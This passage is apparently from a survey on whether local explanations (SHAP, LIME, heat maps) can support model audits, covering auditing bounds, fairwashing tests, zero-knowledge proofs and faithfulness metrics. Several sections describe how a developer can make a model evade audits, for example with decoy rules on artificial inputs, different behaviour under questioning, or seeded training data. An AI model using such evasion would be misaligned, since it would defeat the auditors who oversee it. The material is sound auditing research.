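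SHAP also fails for additive models made of deep trees, even though it recovers each feature's contribution exactly in such models. For a person with an income of 3, the income score is what that income contributes to the output. But if the contribution can jump arbitrarily between 3 and 3.01, we can't infer from this score what any other income contributes.

An explanation becomes informative when it describes the model at more than one point. An anchor without exceptions is informative for trees of any depth because it describes the model's behaviour over a whole box of inputs. A counterfactual is informative for the same reason if it comes with a guarantee that no closer input changes the label, but practical software gives no such guarantee because it stops once it finds a nearby point. For functions with a limited slope, the gradient becomes informative once the developer states a radius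 within which the gradient changes only slowly.

*On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) finds a similar limit for another kind of explanation, which picks out a part of an input, such as some of the words in a text, that is enough to fix the model's output. A weaker version only requires the output to stay the same when other parts of the input are deleted. An explanation of this weaker kind always exists, but on some tasks it gives no information about the classifier.

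### What Günther and colleagues conclude about audits

They conclude that a reader can't deduce anything tangible from the explanation unless the developer states that the model is simple or that the explanation holds over a region. They "find it hard to imagine" that local post-hoc explanations in their current form could be suitable for audits, regulation or high-risk uses. They leave to future work whether added information could make these explanations suitable, or whether regulators should abandon them.

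They argue that sending more explanations would not help, since a set of explanations is uninformative if each one is. This does not follow from the definition alone, because two pieces of evidence can be uninformative separately but decisive together. It does seem to hold for the constructions in their proofs, since a deep tree that can avoid the outputs SHAP uses for one borrower can also avoid those it uses for a hundred.

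Günther and colleagues argue that a local explanation necessarily carries information about inputs other than the one it explains, because every practical method computes the explanation by probing the model at other inputs. This answers the objection that a local explanation is only meant to explain one decision, so it is unfair to ask what it implies about other inputs. The objection matters little for certification anyway, because a certifier approves a system for inputs it hasn't yet received, and an explanation that concerned only one past test image would be irrelevant.

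Being informative is also not enough. If the certifier knows that the lender's model is linear, the SHAP scores (4, 0) are informative because the certifier can infer from them that the weight on income is 2, but the weight on debt is still unknown. Günther and colleagues describe informativeness as only a necessary condition.

### Do the worst cases apply to trained models?

An applicant for approval submits a network with a known architecture and a finite number of weights that has already passed accuracy tests, not an arbitrary differentiable function. Günther and colleagues' definition depends on which models remain possible, whereas a likelihood ratio depends on how probable those models are. If wildly oscillating models are possible but rare, an explanation that is uninformative by their definition could still shift a certifier's beliefs. This argument is weaker if the applicant is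 adversarial, because the applicant could deliberately choose one of the rare models.

Their theory also doesn't measure how much information an explanation contains. They illustrate this with a limit on how quickly the gradient can change. If the limit is 0, the model is linear and the gradient reveals all of it. With no limit, the gradient reveals nothing. The gradient is informative for every value in between, but they can't say which values are small enough for practical use.

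A limit on how fast a model's slope can change lets us use an attribution score to bound the slope at the input. Suppose a model has one feature, its slope never changes at a rate greater than M, the input is 0 and the only baseline is −1. The score is then f(0) − f(−1), which differs from the slope at the input by at most M/2. If the score is 3 and M is 2, the slope is at least 2, so raising the feature slightly must raise the output. If M is 10, the slope could be anywhere from −2 to 8. The fourth model in the earlier table does not satisfy any modest limit, because its slope jumps from 1 to 9.

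Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, proved a version for many features. They assume a method that is complete and linear, gives 0 to ignored features, and changes only moderately when the model does. For inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, its scores equal the gradient times the difference between the input and the baseline, plus a remainder of size at most

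L · d · M / 2

where d is the number of features, M is the model's greatest curvature, and L measures how strongly the method reacts to changes in the model. For a nearly linear loan model with a dozen features, the remainder is small and SHAP scores say nearly as much as the gradient does. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 features, so the bound guarantees very little unless the curvature is minute. A bound can be loose, of course, and actual scores may be much closer to the gradient than it promises. Taimeskhanov and Garreau add that this closeness is a mixed blessing, since the edge-drawing tendency of Gradient×Input might then carry over to every such method.

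Experiments on images fit the general pattern. Günther and colleagues cite findings that the gradients of ordinary image networks are often noisy, while people can often interpret the gradients of networks trained to resist small changes to the input. They also cite accurate image classifiers with low curvature, so a model can be simple in this sense without losing much performance, and an applicant might submit such a model for approval. Integrated Gradients closely tracked the true effects of features in Koenen and Wright's simulations, which used data without interactions, where the theory suggests the method should succeed.

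In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) examined a trained model that predicts chronic heart disease. They calculated SHAP scores for the 50 patients most similar to one patient. The scores for age were positive for some and negative for others, even among people of almost the same age. That patient's age score therefore did not predict the scores of near-identical patients, which is the instability described in the theory.

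A different patient's case is more worrying because the scores looked reasonable. The patient's predicted risk fell as the researchers increased the patient's age and kept everything else fixed. Yet among the 50 nearest patients, the SHAP score for age rose with age, from which a doctor would naturally conclude that the model predicts a higher risk for older patients.

A small invented model shows how this can happen. Let a be a patient's age in decades above a reference patient, and let b be 1 if exercise gives the patient chest pain and 0 if not. The reference patient has a = 0 and b = 0, and the model is

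f = 2a − 3ab

For a patient with chest pain, b is 1 and the output is −a, so the predicted risk falls by 1 with each decade of age. The SHAP score for age is the average of its effect without chest pain, 2a, and its effect with chest pain, −a. This average is 0.5a, so the score rises by 0.5 with each decade. The score for chest pain is −1.5a, and the two scores add up to the correct total, −a. A plot of the age score alone would therefore rise with age even though this patient's predicted risk falls.

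Without such interactions, several SHAP scores are much more useful than one. In an additive model, the difference between two people's scores for a feature is exactly the change in output when that feature moves from one person's value to the other's. The fourth model in the one-feature table has a score of −2 at z = 0 and −1.5 at z = 0.5, so its output rises by 0.5 between those points, which can't be inferred from the first score alone. The reader has to know that the model is additive, or nearly so in the region of interest, and the scores don't establish that.

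The 2026 paper proposes to supply the missing information on an "explanation card", which shows the SHAP scores for a group of similar patients and adds two boundary lines. The software calculates the lines by changing each patient's age and recording the largest and smallest resulting changes in the prediction. Readers should use the plot of scores to see what the model does with age only where the lines are close together. One of the heart-disease examples passed this check, and the example with the misleading upward trend failed it. So the problem occurs in an ordinary trained model, but not for every patient, and there are too few examples to tell how often it occurs.

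A blog post, *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, objects to "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on XAI methods until researchers have worked out exactly what they measure. It accepts many of the criticisms, but mainly as guidance for research. This is a fair defence of developers who use attribution scores to debug their own models, because a misleading score wastes only a little of their time and a good one suggests an experiment that will settle the matter. The defence does not cover a certifier who accepts the score as evidence without that experiment.

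The explanation card works because it includes boundary lines, which come from changing the age and rerunning the model. These lines show how the prediction responds to age even without the SHAP scores.

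## Can an auditor check an explanation it has been given?

An auditor can check some things about an explanation, depending on what the applicant discloses. An explanation card requires rerunning the model, which a company may not let outsiders do if it treats the model as a trade secret. The auditor may then have only a file of past inputs, the model's decisions on them, and the explanations the company sent out.

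### Auditing from records alone

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, asked how many such records an auditor needs to find out whether the explanations match the model. They treat an explanation of an input x as a region R around x and a simple classifier g that should agree with the model f inside R. For an anchor, R is the box of inputs that satisfy the rule, and g gives every input in R the same label. For LIME and the gradient, g is linear and R is a neighbourhood of x whose size is usually not given.

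The local loss of an explanation is the share of inputs in its own region that it gets wrong:

local loss = P( g(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ falls in R )

Here x′ is a random input of the kind the model receives in use. The auditor sets a threshold γ, such as 10%, and tries to estimate the share of inputs whose explanations have a local loss of at least γ. The average local loss over all inputs couldn't distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones, though it would be simpler.

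An explanation is hard to check when few borrowers fall inside its region. Suppose the lender explains an approval with the rule "income at least 3 and debt below 2", and a tenth of all borrowers satisfy it. In a file of 1,000 borrowers, about 100 fall inside the region, and if the lender refused 30 of them, the rule's local loss is about 30%. If only one borrower in a million satisfies the rule, the file will almost certainly contain nobody in the region except the borrower who received the explanation. The auditor then has no other decisions to compare and cannot tell a real rule from an invented one.

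Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call the share of the population in the smallest region the locality, λ. They proved that, whatever procedure the auditor uses, some model and set of explanations will make the estimate wrong at least a third of the time if the number of records is no more than

c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁·ε))

They also found a procedure that succeeds with roughly this many records, leaving out constants and logarithms:

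1/ε₂² + 1/(λ · γ² · ε₁²)

Here ε₁ is the relative error the auditor accepts in the threshold, ε₂ is the error accepted in the estimated share, and ε is the larger of the two, while c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. When the tolerances are small, both formulas grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ, so regions a thousand times smaller require about a thousand times as many records. Even with regions that hold 1% of the population, a threshold of 10% and an ε₁ of 10%, the second formula gives about a million records.

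Guarantees of this kind can be very pessimistic. On census income data, *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) derived a guarantee for computing one kind of local explanation that needs about 10¹¹ samples, although about 1,000 were enough in practice. The lower bound also shows only that some model defeats the auditor, and an ordinary model may be much easier to audit. A certifier who suspects the applicant can rely less on this, because the applicant chooses the model.

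### How small the regions get

To show how small the regions can be, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed data on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, with radii that are almost equal. The classifier gives one label to the middle sphere and the other label to the inner and outer spheres. Now take a point on the outer sphere and try to describe the classifier around it with a linear rule. A large ball around the point includes curved layers with different labels, which no flat boundary can separate. A small ball avoids this, but contains almost no data. They proved that the explanation must either have a local loss of at least 1/6 or cover a share of the population no larger than

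3^(1−d)

With 21 features, about as many as in the German loan records, this is 3⁻²⁰, or about 3 inputs in 10 billion. An auditor would expect to draw about 3.5 billion records before seeing one in that region. The theorem's bound on the whole audit is lower. With both tolerances at 0.01, the constants in the proof guarantee failure only for audits of up to about 230,000 records, which is still far more than most companies would hand over.

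The layered spheres are an extreme case. For the linear loan model, the gradient describes the model everywhere, so the explanation's region could be the whole population. Trained models lie somewhere in between, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg rely on informal arguments for real data. They point out that a SmoothGrad map is so specific to its photograph that the linear classifier it implies would hardly work on any other. They think anchors can be audited on tables with few columns, but on images the anchor's region consists largely of pictures pasted over one another, which would not occur among real photographs.

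*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) supports the negative result for anchors. The number of records an auditor needs can grow with the size of the largest set of inputs in which none falls in another's region, and this set is large when there are many small, separate regions. The paper also proves that estimating the average label in each region can be hard even for an auditor who knows the model completely, because the averages depend on which inputs occur in use. Disclosing the model therefore doesn't remove the need for realistic data.

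The framework doesn't cover SHAP, because SHAP scores define neither a region nor a classifier that should hold within it. An auditor with access to the model can recompute the scores, but has no local loss to measure.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also stress that an explanation must pass the audit to be trusted, but that passing is not enough. An explanation whose region contains only x has a local loss of zero, yet it gives the reader no information beyond the decision. An applicant can therefore lower the loss by shrinking the regions, which also makes the audit harder. A certifier could prevent this by requiring the applicant to state each region and by setting a minimum share of realistic inputs that each region must cover.

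### Summaries of a whole model

Auditing from records is easier when the explanation is a simple model that summarises the whole original model, because the auditor can then test it against every record. The auditor can quickly measure fidelity, the share of decisions on which the two models agree, but a fairwashed summary can also have high fidelity.

Suppose a model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. A company can show a summary that refuses ten of the approved men and approves ten of the refused women, so that it approves 50 of each. The summary still agrees with the model on 90% of each group. However, its errors all go against men and in favour of women, whereas an honest summary would tend to make similar errors in both groups.

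Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, turned this pattern into a test. For each group, they calculate how often the summary approves people the model approved and how often it approves people the model refused. They flag the summary if the two groups' rates differ by more than a threshold. On the COMPAS data, they manipulated a decision tree that summarised a random forest. When the gap between groups had halved, the difference measured by the test had quadrupled.

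Comparing the gap in the summary with the gap in the model is not enough to detect cheating, because an honest but imperfect summary also shrinks the gap. Suppose the model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and the summary reproduces 90% of approvals and wrongly approves 10% of refusals in both groups. The summary then approves 58 men and 42 women, a gap of 16 points instead of 20, which makes the model look fairer than it is even though nobody has cheated.

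A company that knows about the test can still hide unfairness, though the test limits how much. One COMPAS model had an unfairness gap of 21.4 points. With the threshold at 0.2, the company could still present a summary with no gap. With the threshold at 0.1, the fairest summary that escaped detection had a gap of 10.7 points, half the true figure. The auditor could have calculated the true gap from the model's decisions alone.

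### Asking the model questions

An auditor who can submit their own inputs doesn't have to wait for neighbouring records, and *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) explains why a single answer is never enough. A bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour will give some other reason. Software can do the same by making the discriminatory decision first, then finding a harmless model that makes the same decision for this customer, and explaining that model instead. Such models are easy to find, since half of all possible harmless yes-or-no models agree with any given decision. The explanation fits the customer's own case, so checking it against that case won't reveal the deception.

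An auditor can expose a false explanation by finding two inputs that differ only in forbidden features but get different decisions, which proves that the model uses those features. In one example, a bouncer tells a 62-year-old that people in disguise may not enter, and then admits a 49-year-old in the same disguise.

Le Merrer and Trédan measured how often such pairs occur by training 30 small networks on the German loan records. They took 50 held-out profiles and replaced four sensitive features in each with those of every other profile. The decision changed in 4.25% of cases. When they replaced only the feature that combines sex and marital status, it changed in 0.27%. They calculate that a user would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident of finding a contradiction if the model discriminates. These figures seem cautious. If the pairs are independent,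 the chance of finding no contradiction in n pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the rate at which decisions change, and this falls below 1% after about 107 pairs in the first case and 1,700 in the second.

They take these numbers as evidence that detection is hard, which is reasonable for a bank customer, whose account the bank can block after a few dozen requests. A certifier with the model on a test bench could run 2,555 pairs in seconds. The more serious limitation for a certifier is that, although a contradictory pair proves discrimination, failing to find one doesn't prove fairness, because a model may use the forbidden feature only in rare cases.

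To find a contradiction, the auditor also needs an explanation that makes a general claim, such as "people in disguise may not enter". If the bouncer had instead given the 62-year-old an attribution score of −0.4 for the disguise, admitting the 49-year-old would not contradict it. The auditor could still learn that age matters by comparing the two decisions, but not from the explanation.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations become redundant once an auditor can query the model. Even the most basic check of an explanation requires queries, which the auditor could instead use to test the model directly for discrimination, with data and measures of their own choosing. This seems right when the supplier has something to hide, because its explanations will direct attention away from the fault. An honest supplier's explanation may still save the auditor time by helping them choose which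 inputs to test.

Queries can still mislead an auditor if the model behaves differently when tested. When Le Merrer and Trédan put random values into sensitive features, the decision changed more often, in about 8% of cases, but they warn that a company could recognise such artificial profiles. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* looks for inconsistencies that appear when a company changes its answers to satisfy an audit. In its 2023 experiments on census incomes, the test caught a company 80% of the time when it changed answers at random, but only 57% of the time when it shifted the model's scores.

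### What each level of access exposes

With the weights and the code, an auditor can recompute the explanation and run the weight randomisation test on the applicant's own network. They can also look for a deliberate switch between two sets of rules, but a switch that the network learned during training will not appear in the code. With the training data, the auditor can choose the baseline, compare the model's behaviour on real and artificial inputs, and retrain the model with other settings.

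| What the auditor has | Invented explanation | Model that behaves differently when questioned | Explanation method that ignores the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of decisions and explanations | Only if enough records share a region | No | No |
| Free queries | Often, if the explanation makes a general claim | Only by comparison with records from real use | Not on the applicant's own network |
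| Weights and code | Yes, by recomputing it | A switch in the code, but not always one in the weights | Yes, with the weight test |
| Training data as well | Yes | More often, by comparing real and artificial inputs | Yes, with the weight and label tests |

A certifier who has what the bottom row of the table lists can establish that the applicant computed the SHAP scores honestly, but the score of 0 for debt in the loan model remains as ambiguous as before.

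### Proofs that keep the model secret

Cryptography can provide part of this assurance without disclosing the weights. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for a bank that wants to keep its model confidential but must explain its decisions. The system combines two established tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. A commitment is a string that the bank calculates from the weights and publishes. The string doesn't reveal the weights, but the bank can't later find different weights that match it. A zero-knowledge proof convinces another party that a hidden quantity satisfies a stated condition, without revealing anything else about it.

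The bank commits to its weights once, before any customer sends an input. For each input, it returns a decision, a LIME explanation and a proof that it calculated both from the committed weights. A dishonest bank could choose LIME's perturbed copies of the input to get the explanation it wants, so the bank and the customer each contribute a random number and the system generates the copies from the sum. The proof covers the model's output on every copy. To save time, it shows that the submitted solution to the regression that produces LIME's scores is close enough to the best one, instead of repeating the regression.

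Yadav and colleagues tested this on three datasets with 14 to 23 features, using 300 perturbed copies for each explanation. Generating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes, checking one took about 0.12 seconds, and each proof was about 13 kilobytes. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, with fewer than a thousand weights, and rounding the weights to suit the cryptography reduced accuracy by about 1%. Image networks have millions of weights, so these times are a poor guide to how long the same process would take for a runway detector.

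The proof rules out an invented explanation, a different model for each customer, and settings the bank chooses after seeing the input. As Yadav and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't rule out a model that its developer trained to produce innocent explanations. The disguised COMPAS classifier described earlier decided by race while LIME gave race a score of 0. Its developer could commit to that classifier, run LIME exactly as specified and supply a valid proof. The likelihood ratio would still be 1. The proof would guarantee that 0 is LIME's true output for this model, but not that the model ignores race.

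Yadav and colleagues suggest closing this gap with a proof of training. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides one for XGBoost, a widely used method for building tree-based models. The proof shows that a stated algorithm produced the model from a committed dataset, without revealing the data or the model. That would expose a developer who secretly added a penalty during training to make explanations look innocent. But the developer still chooses the dataset, and could add artificial records with innocent labels so that the standard algorithm produces a model whose explanations look innocent. Both the proof of training and the proof of the explanation would then be valid.

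## Can an explanation method be validated?

Even if an applicant proves that it calculated its attribution scores honestly, the attribution method may describe models incorrectly. An engineer can check a thermometer in melting ice because the right reading there is 0 °C, but nobody knows the right attribution scores for a trained network. Researchers therefore validate attribution methods indirectly. They delete the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how the output changes, or they train a model with a deliberate fault and see whether the explanation reveals it.

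### Deleting the highest-ranked features

The blurring test that Binder and colleagues used is one kind of deletion test. In the general procedure, software replaces the pixel that a heat map ranks highest with some neutral value, runs the classifier again, replaces the next pixel, and so on. If the ranking is right, the classifier's confidence should fall quickly. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, give the formula for the average fall over L steps:

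AOPC = average over all images of (1/(L + 1)) · Σ (f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾))

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, the sum runs from k = 1 to L, and a higher value is better. Testers can also start with the lowest-ranked pixels. The output should then barely change, so a lower value is better. Another version replaces one pixel at a time and calculates the correlation between each pixel's score and the drop in output when it is replaced.

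Researchers call these measures faithfulness metrics, but they measure faithfulness only if replacing a pixel removes its information and does nothing else. Setting pixels to black removes no information from a background that is already black. Replacing the pixels along an edge with the dataset's average colour lowers the edge's contrast but doesn't remove the edge.

Replacing pixels can also add something to the image. A photograph with a hundred randomly coloured dots is off-distribution, so the classifier's confidence may fall because of the dots rather than the missing pixels. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) warn that changing only a few pixels can act as an adversarial attack, in which tiny changes make a network err, and that once most of the pixels have been replaced, the picture no longer resembles anything in the training data. Tomsett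 and colleagues add that nobody can tell in advance which replacement will keep a picture realistic.

In the loan model, an explanation method gets a perfect score when its baseline matches the values the tester uses as replacements. The borrower with income 3 and debt 1 has an output of 5. Replacing income with 0 lowers the output by 6, and replacing debt with 0 raises it by 1, which matches the Gradient×Input scores of (6, −1). If the tester instead uses the reference borrower's figures, replacing income lowers the output by 4 and replacing debt leaves it unchanged, which matches the SHAP scores.

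A dishonest applicant can also exploit off-distribution inputs. The disguised COMPAS classifier used race to classify real records and a decoy feature to classify artificial ones. Replacing one field of a real record with an arbitrary value often produces an artificial record, so a deletion test would partly measure the decoy rule and tend to confirm LIME's false explanation.

### Deleting and retraining

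ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, avoids off-distribution inputs by training a new network on the damaged pictures. The tester calculates a heat map for every training image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels, and trains a network with the same structure and starting weights on the altered images. If the heat maps ranked the right pixels highest, the new network should be much less accurate than the original.

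Tomsett and colleagues left ROAR out of their experiments because it requires training many networks from scratch and can only score a method as a whole, not an individual heat map. It is also weak as certification evidence because it tests a different network from the one the applicant submits. Suppose a runway detector relies on the approach lights and a faithful heat map highlights them. If the tester erases the lights from every training image, the retrained network can learn to recognise the runway itself, and its accuracy may hardly fall, in which case the faithful map would get a poor score. ROAR measures whether the deleted pixels contained information that the remaining pixels lack, but a network may well rely on pixels whose information is also available elsewhere in the image.

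### How consistent the scores are

Tomsett and colleagues tested whether faithfulness metrics are consistent, using statistics that psychologists apply to tests of people. They could not check whether the metrics are correct, since that would require the right heat maps. They trained a network to 86% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten categories. On all 10,000 test images, they scored four attribution methods: the gradient, Gradient×Input, SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP. They added an edge detector as a control. They replaced up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels with either the average colour or random colours.

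When the highest-ranked pixels were deleted first, Gradient×Input scored best if the deleted pixels were replaced with the average colour, and SHAP scored best if they were replaced with random colours. When the lowest-ranked pixels were deleted first, the order reversed, and the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scored best. Both rank large areas of flat colour low, and replacing part of a flat area with the average colour changes the picture little. An edge detector, which contains no information about the network, can therefore be rated as one of its most faithful explanations.

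They also measured whether the metrics ranked the methods in the same order on every image, using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is how much the ranking differs between images, and Dₑ is how much it would differ by chance. The value is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if the rankings are random, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48. It fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which was ranked more consistently than the real methods. The value for the version that replaces one pixel at a time never exceeded 0.18, and that version's scores correlated only weakly with those from deleting the highest-ranked pixels in sequence (0.00 to 0.34, depending on the attribution method).

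A ranking that changes from image to image doesn't prove that a metric is wrong, because one method may be better on frogs and another on ships. But that would not explain why the ranking changes with the replacement colour, or why it reverses when deletion starts from the other end. Tomsett and colleagues tested one small network and present their results as showing that such metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are. They advise developers to repeat the checks on their own model and data.

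### Choosing the settings to get the desired winner

Wickstrøm and colleagues asked how much a researcher could gain by choosing the settings of a faithfulness metric. They tested three sizes for the block of pixels to delete, three kinds of replacement (two kinds of random noise, and blurring), and attribution scores with and without rescaling, which gives 18 combinations of settings that are all common in published work. They compared LRP, the gradient and KernelSHAP by the area under the curve of the classifier's output as pixels are deleted, where lower is better.

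On handwritten digits, the gradient did best when pixels were replaced with uniform random noise, scoring 20.23 against 23.94 for KernelSHAP and 25.19 for LRP (lower is better). When the pixels were blurred instead, LRP did best with 19.31 and the gradient scored 22.96. On small chest X-rays, any of the three methods could be made to do best.

| Settings on chest X-rays | LRP | Gradient | KernelSHAP | Winner |
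|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common choice | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 | LRP |
| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 | LRP |
| Chosen to favour the gradient | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 | Gradient |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 | KernelSHAP |

Some of these margins are tiny, and on ImageNet photographs, choosing settings to favour a method seemed to fail. The gradient scored best there under the common settings and under all three sets chosen to favour one method. But when Wickstrøm and colleagues averaged each method's rank over all the combinations, the gradient came last on ImageNet, so it must have done badly under most of the other settings. A result that looks robust across several settings can still depend on which settings are reported.

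One proposed remedy is the average rank, which requires a method to do well under many settings. Over all four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and the gradient 0.41, on a scale where 0 is best. The standard deviations were as large as 0.31, so these averages are no basis for choosing between LRP and KernelSHAP. Someone also has to decide which settings are reasonable, and that choice can be manipulated in the same way. A more basic problem for a certifier is that a rank only compares methods with each other, so the best of the three may still be too inaccurate to use as evidence.

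A researcher can check a faithfulness metric by applying it to a model whose fault is known in advance. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) did this for a new family of faithfulness tests and found that they agreed with the results on a model with a planted spurious correlation, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with it. This check judges the metric against the planted fault, so its value depends on what planted faults can establish by themselves.

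### Planting a fault

Testers can in principle measure both probabilities in the likelihood ratio by planting a fault in some models. They can then compare how often an explanation points to the fault in models that have it and in models that don't.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs using images in which every bird was pasted onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. To check what it had learned, they showed it backgrounds with no animal in them, and it sorted 97% correctly, so it had learned the backgrounds. They then calculated heat maps with 15 attribution methods and compared them with an ideal map using SSIM, the measure of visual similarity from the randomisation tests.

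Their stricter ideal map gave all the importance to the background and none to the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 for similarity to this map, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. Their looser ideal map weighted the background by each method's own heat map of the background alone, and all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against it. They conclude that attribution methods can diagnose this kind of fault.

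The high scores on the looser comparison are weaker evidence than they appear. A method that only traced edges would draw the bamboo whether or not a dog stood in front of it, so its two maps would be similar whatever the network had learned. Guided Backpropagation, which comes close to doing this, scored 0.82. To learn whether the maps reveal the fault, a tester has to compare them with maps from a network without it.

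Adebayo and colleagues also mislabelled 10% of the training images. The heat maps for these images were almost the same as those from a network trained with the right labels, with similarities between 0.73 and 0.99. When they randomized weights, the modified backpropagation methods were again insensitive to the upper layers. They also showed pictures of clothes to networks trained on digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet. The maps often looked like those from a network trained on clothes, although for most methods the pixel rankings were unrelated.

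Finally, they asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Each tester saw photographs, predictions and heat maps and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

| Heat maps shown | Median rating, sound model | Median rating, model relying on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 |

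The gradient and SmoothGrad maps seem to have helped, although some participants still recommended the faulty model. Most participants who saw the faulty model said that the maps highlighted something other than what they expected, but they rejected it less firmly than models that gave wrong answers, which they judged mainly by their predictions. Adebayo and colleagues note that people know what dogs look like, and that they might depend more on heat maps when they can't judge the answers themselves.

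### When the reviewer doesn't know what to look for

In the birds-and-dogs experiment, the researchers knew where the fault was. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the person reading the explanation doesn't know what the fault is. They trained networks to estimate a child's age group from a hand X-ray, to grade arthritis in knees, and to identify dog breeds. In the training data, they added an artefact (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a slight blurring of the background) to the images of one category only.

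They verified each fault by experiment. They took images that a network had not placed in the affected category, added the artefact, and counted how often the network then chose that category. They called a network faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every artefact and category.

Each figure in the table is the similarity between the heat map of a tagged image and an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

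| Method | X-rays, faulty network | X-rays, sound network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The faulty networks' maps resemble the ideal one, but the sound networks' maps resemble it almost as much. For the gradient on dog photographs, the sound network's map was closer to the ideal than the faulty network's. SSIM may exaggerate the problem, because the ideal map and any heat map with only a few bright spots are both almost entirely blank. These figures also measure similarity rather than probability, so they don't directly give a likelihood ratio. They still suggest that a bright tag on a heat map is poor evidence that the network relies on the tag.

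Next, Adebayo and colleagues considered a reviewer who sees only images without the tag, and compared the faulty network's maps with the sound network's. The similarity on X-rays was 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other methods. They concluded that none of the methods warns the reviewer. By their own rule of thumb, a similarity below 0.4 is weak, so most of the maps did change. But a reviewer would not recognise the change as a warning, because they have no sound network to compare with, and two sound networks might differ just as much. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations can reveal unknown spurious correlations, and its subtitle states that some "may be effective" at this. The dispute matters less to a certifier than to a researcher, since an applicant who had a network known to be sound would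 submit that one.

The background blur was the hardest artefact to find, and all the attribution methods struggled with it even when the test images contained it. A heat map shows which regions of an image influenced the network's output, but not which property of a region, such as blur, was responsible.

In a further user study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5. One group saw SmoothGrad maps. A second saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a category's score responds to a concept, such as stripes, that the user defines with example images. A third saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction, and a control group saw only predictions. The researchers warned half of the participants about possible artefacts.

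The control group gave the faulty model a median rating of 4. People who saw explanations but had not been warned gave it 3, whichever explanation they saw, so the explanations made them somewhat more cautious but did not lead them to reject it. Among people who had been warned, those with TCAV gave it 2, but those with SmoothGrad maps gave it 3, the same as without a warning. TCAV probably did best because it names the artefact, but somebody must first think to test for stripes. Anyone who suspects stripes can also test for them directly by adding them to a picture and running the model, which is how the researchers knew which models were faulty.

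### The horse photographs

The best-known success of heat maps was finding a fault that nobody had planted. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) named this kind of fault after Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when he couldn't see them.

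Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a long-used benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises many small patches of a picture as a long list of numbers and applies a linear rule to the list. Both were good at recognising horses, with an average precision of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier. The difference was not statistically significant, and the test results gave no sign that the two worked differently.

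The LRP heat maps highlighted the horse and its rider for the neural network, but for the Fisher vector classifier they highlighted the lower left corner of the picture, where a line of text named the photograph's source. Lapuschkin and colleagues found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse photographs. Nobody had noticed the tags when the benchmark was set up, and because the test photographs had them too, relying on them improved the classifier's test score.

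Removing the tag from a horse photograph stopped the Fisher vector classifier from recognising the horse but left the neural network's output virtually unchanged. Adding the tag to a picture of a sports car on a green meadow changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

This experiment would be convincing even if LRP were a poor method. Four-fifths of the horse photographs have no tag, so the classifier's failure on a horse without one can't be blamed on an unrealistic picture. Some versions of LRP barely respond to a network's later layers, but an unreliable method can still lead to a good experiment. Here, the heat map drew attention to a corner of the picture that nobody had thought to examine.

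The same classifier recognised boats mostly by the water beneath them. When Lapuschkin and colleagues showed it a shipwreck on land, it answered "aeroplane".

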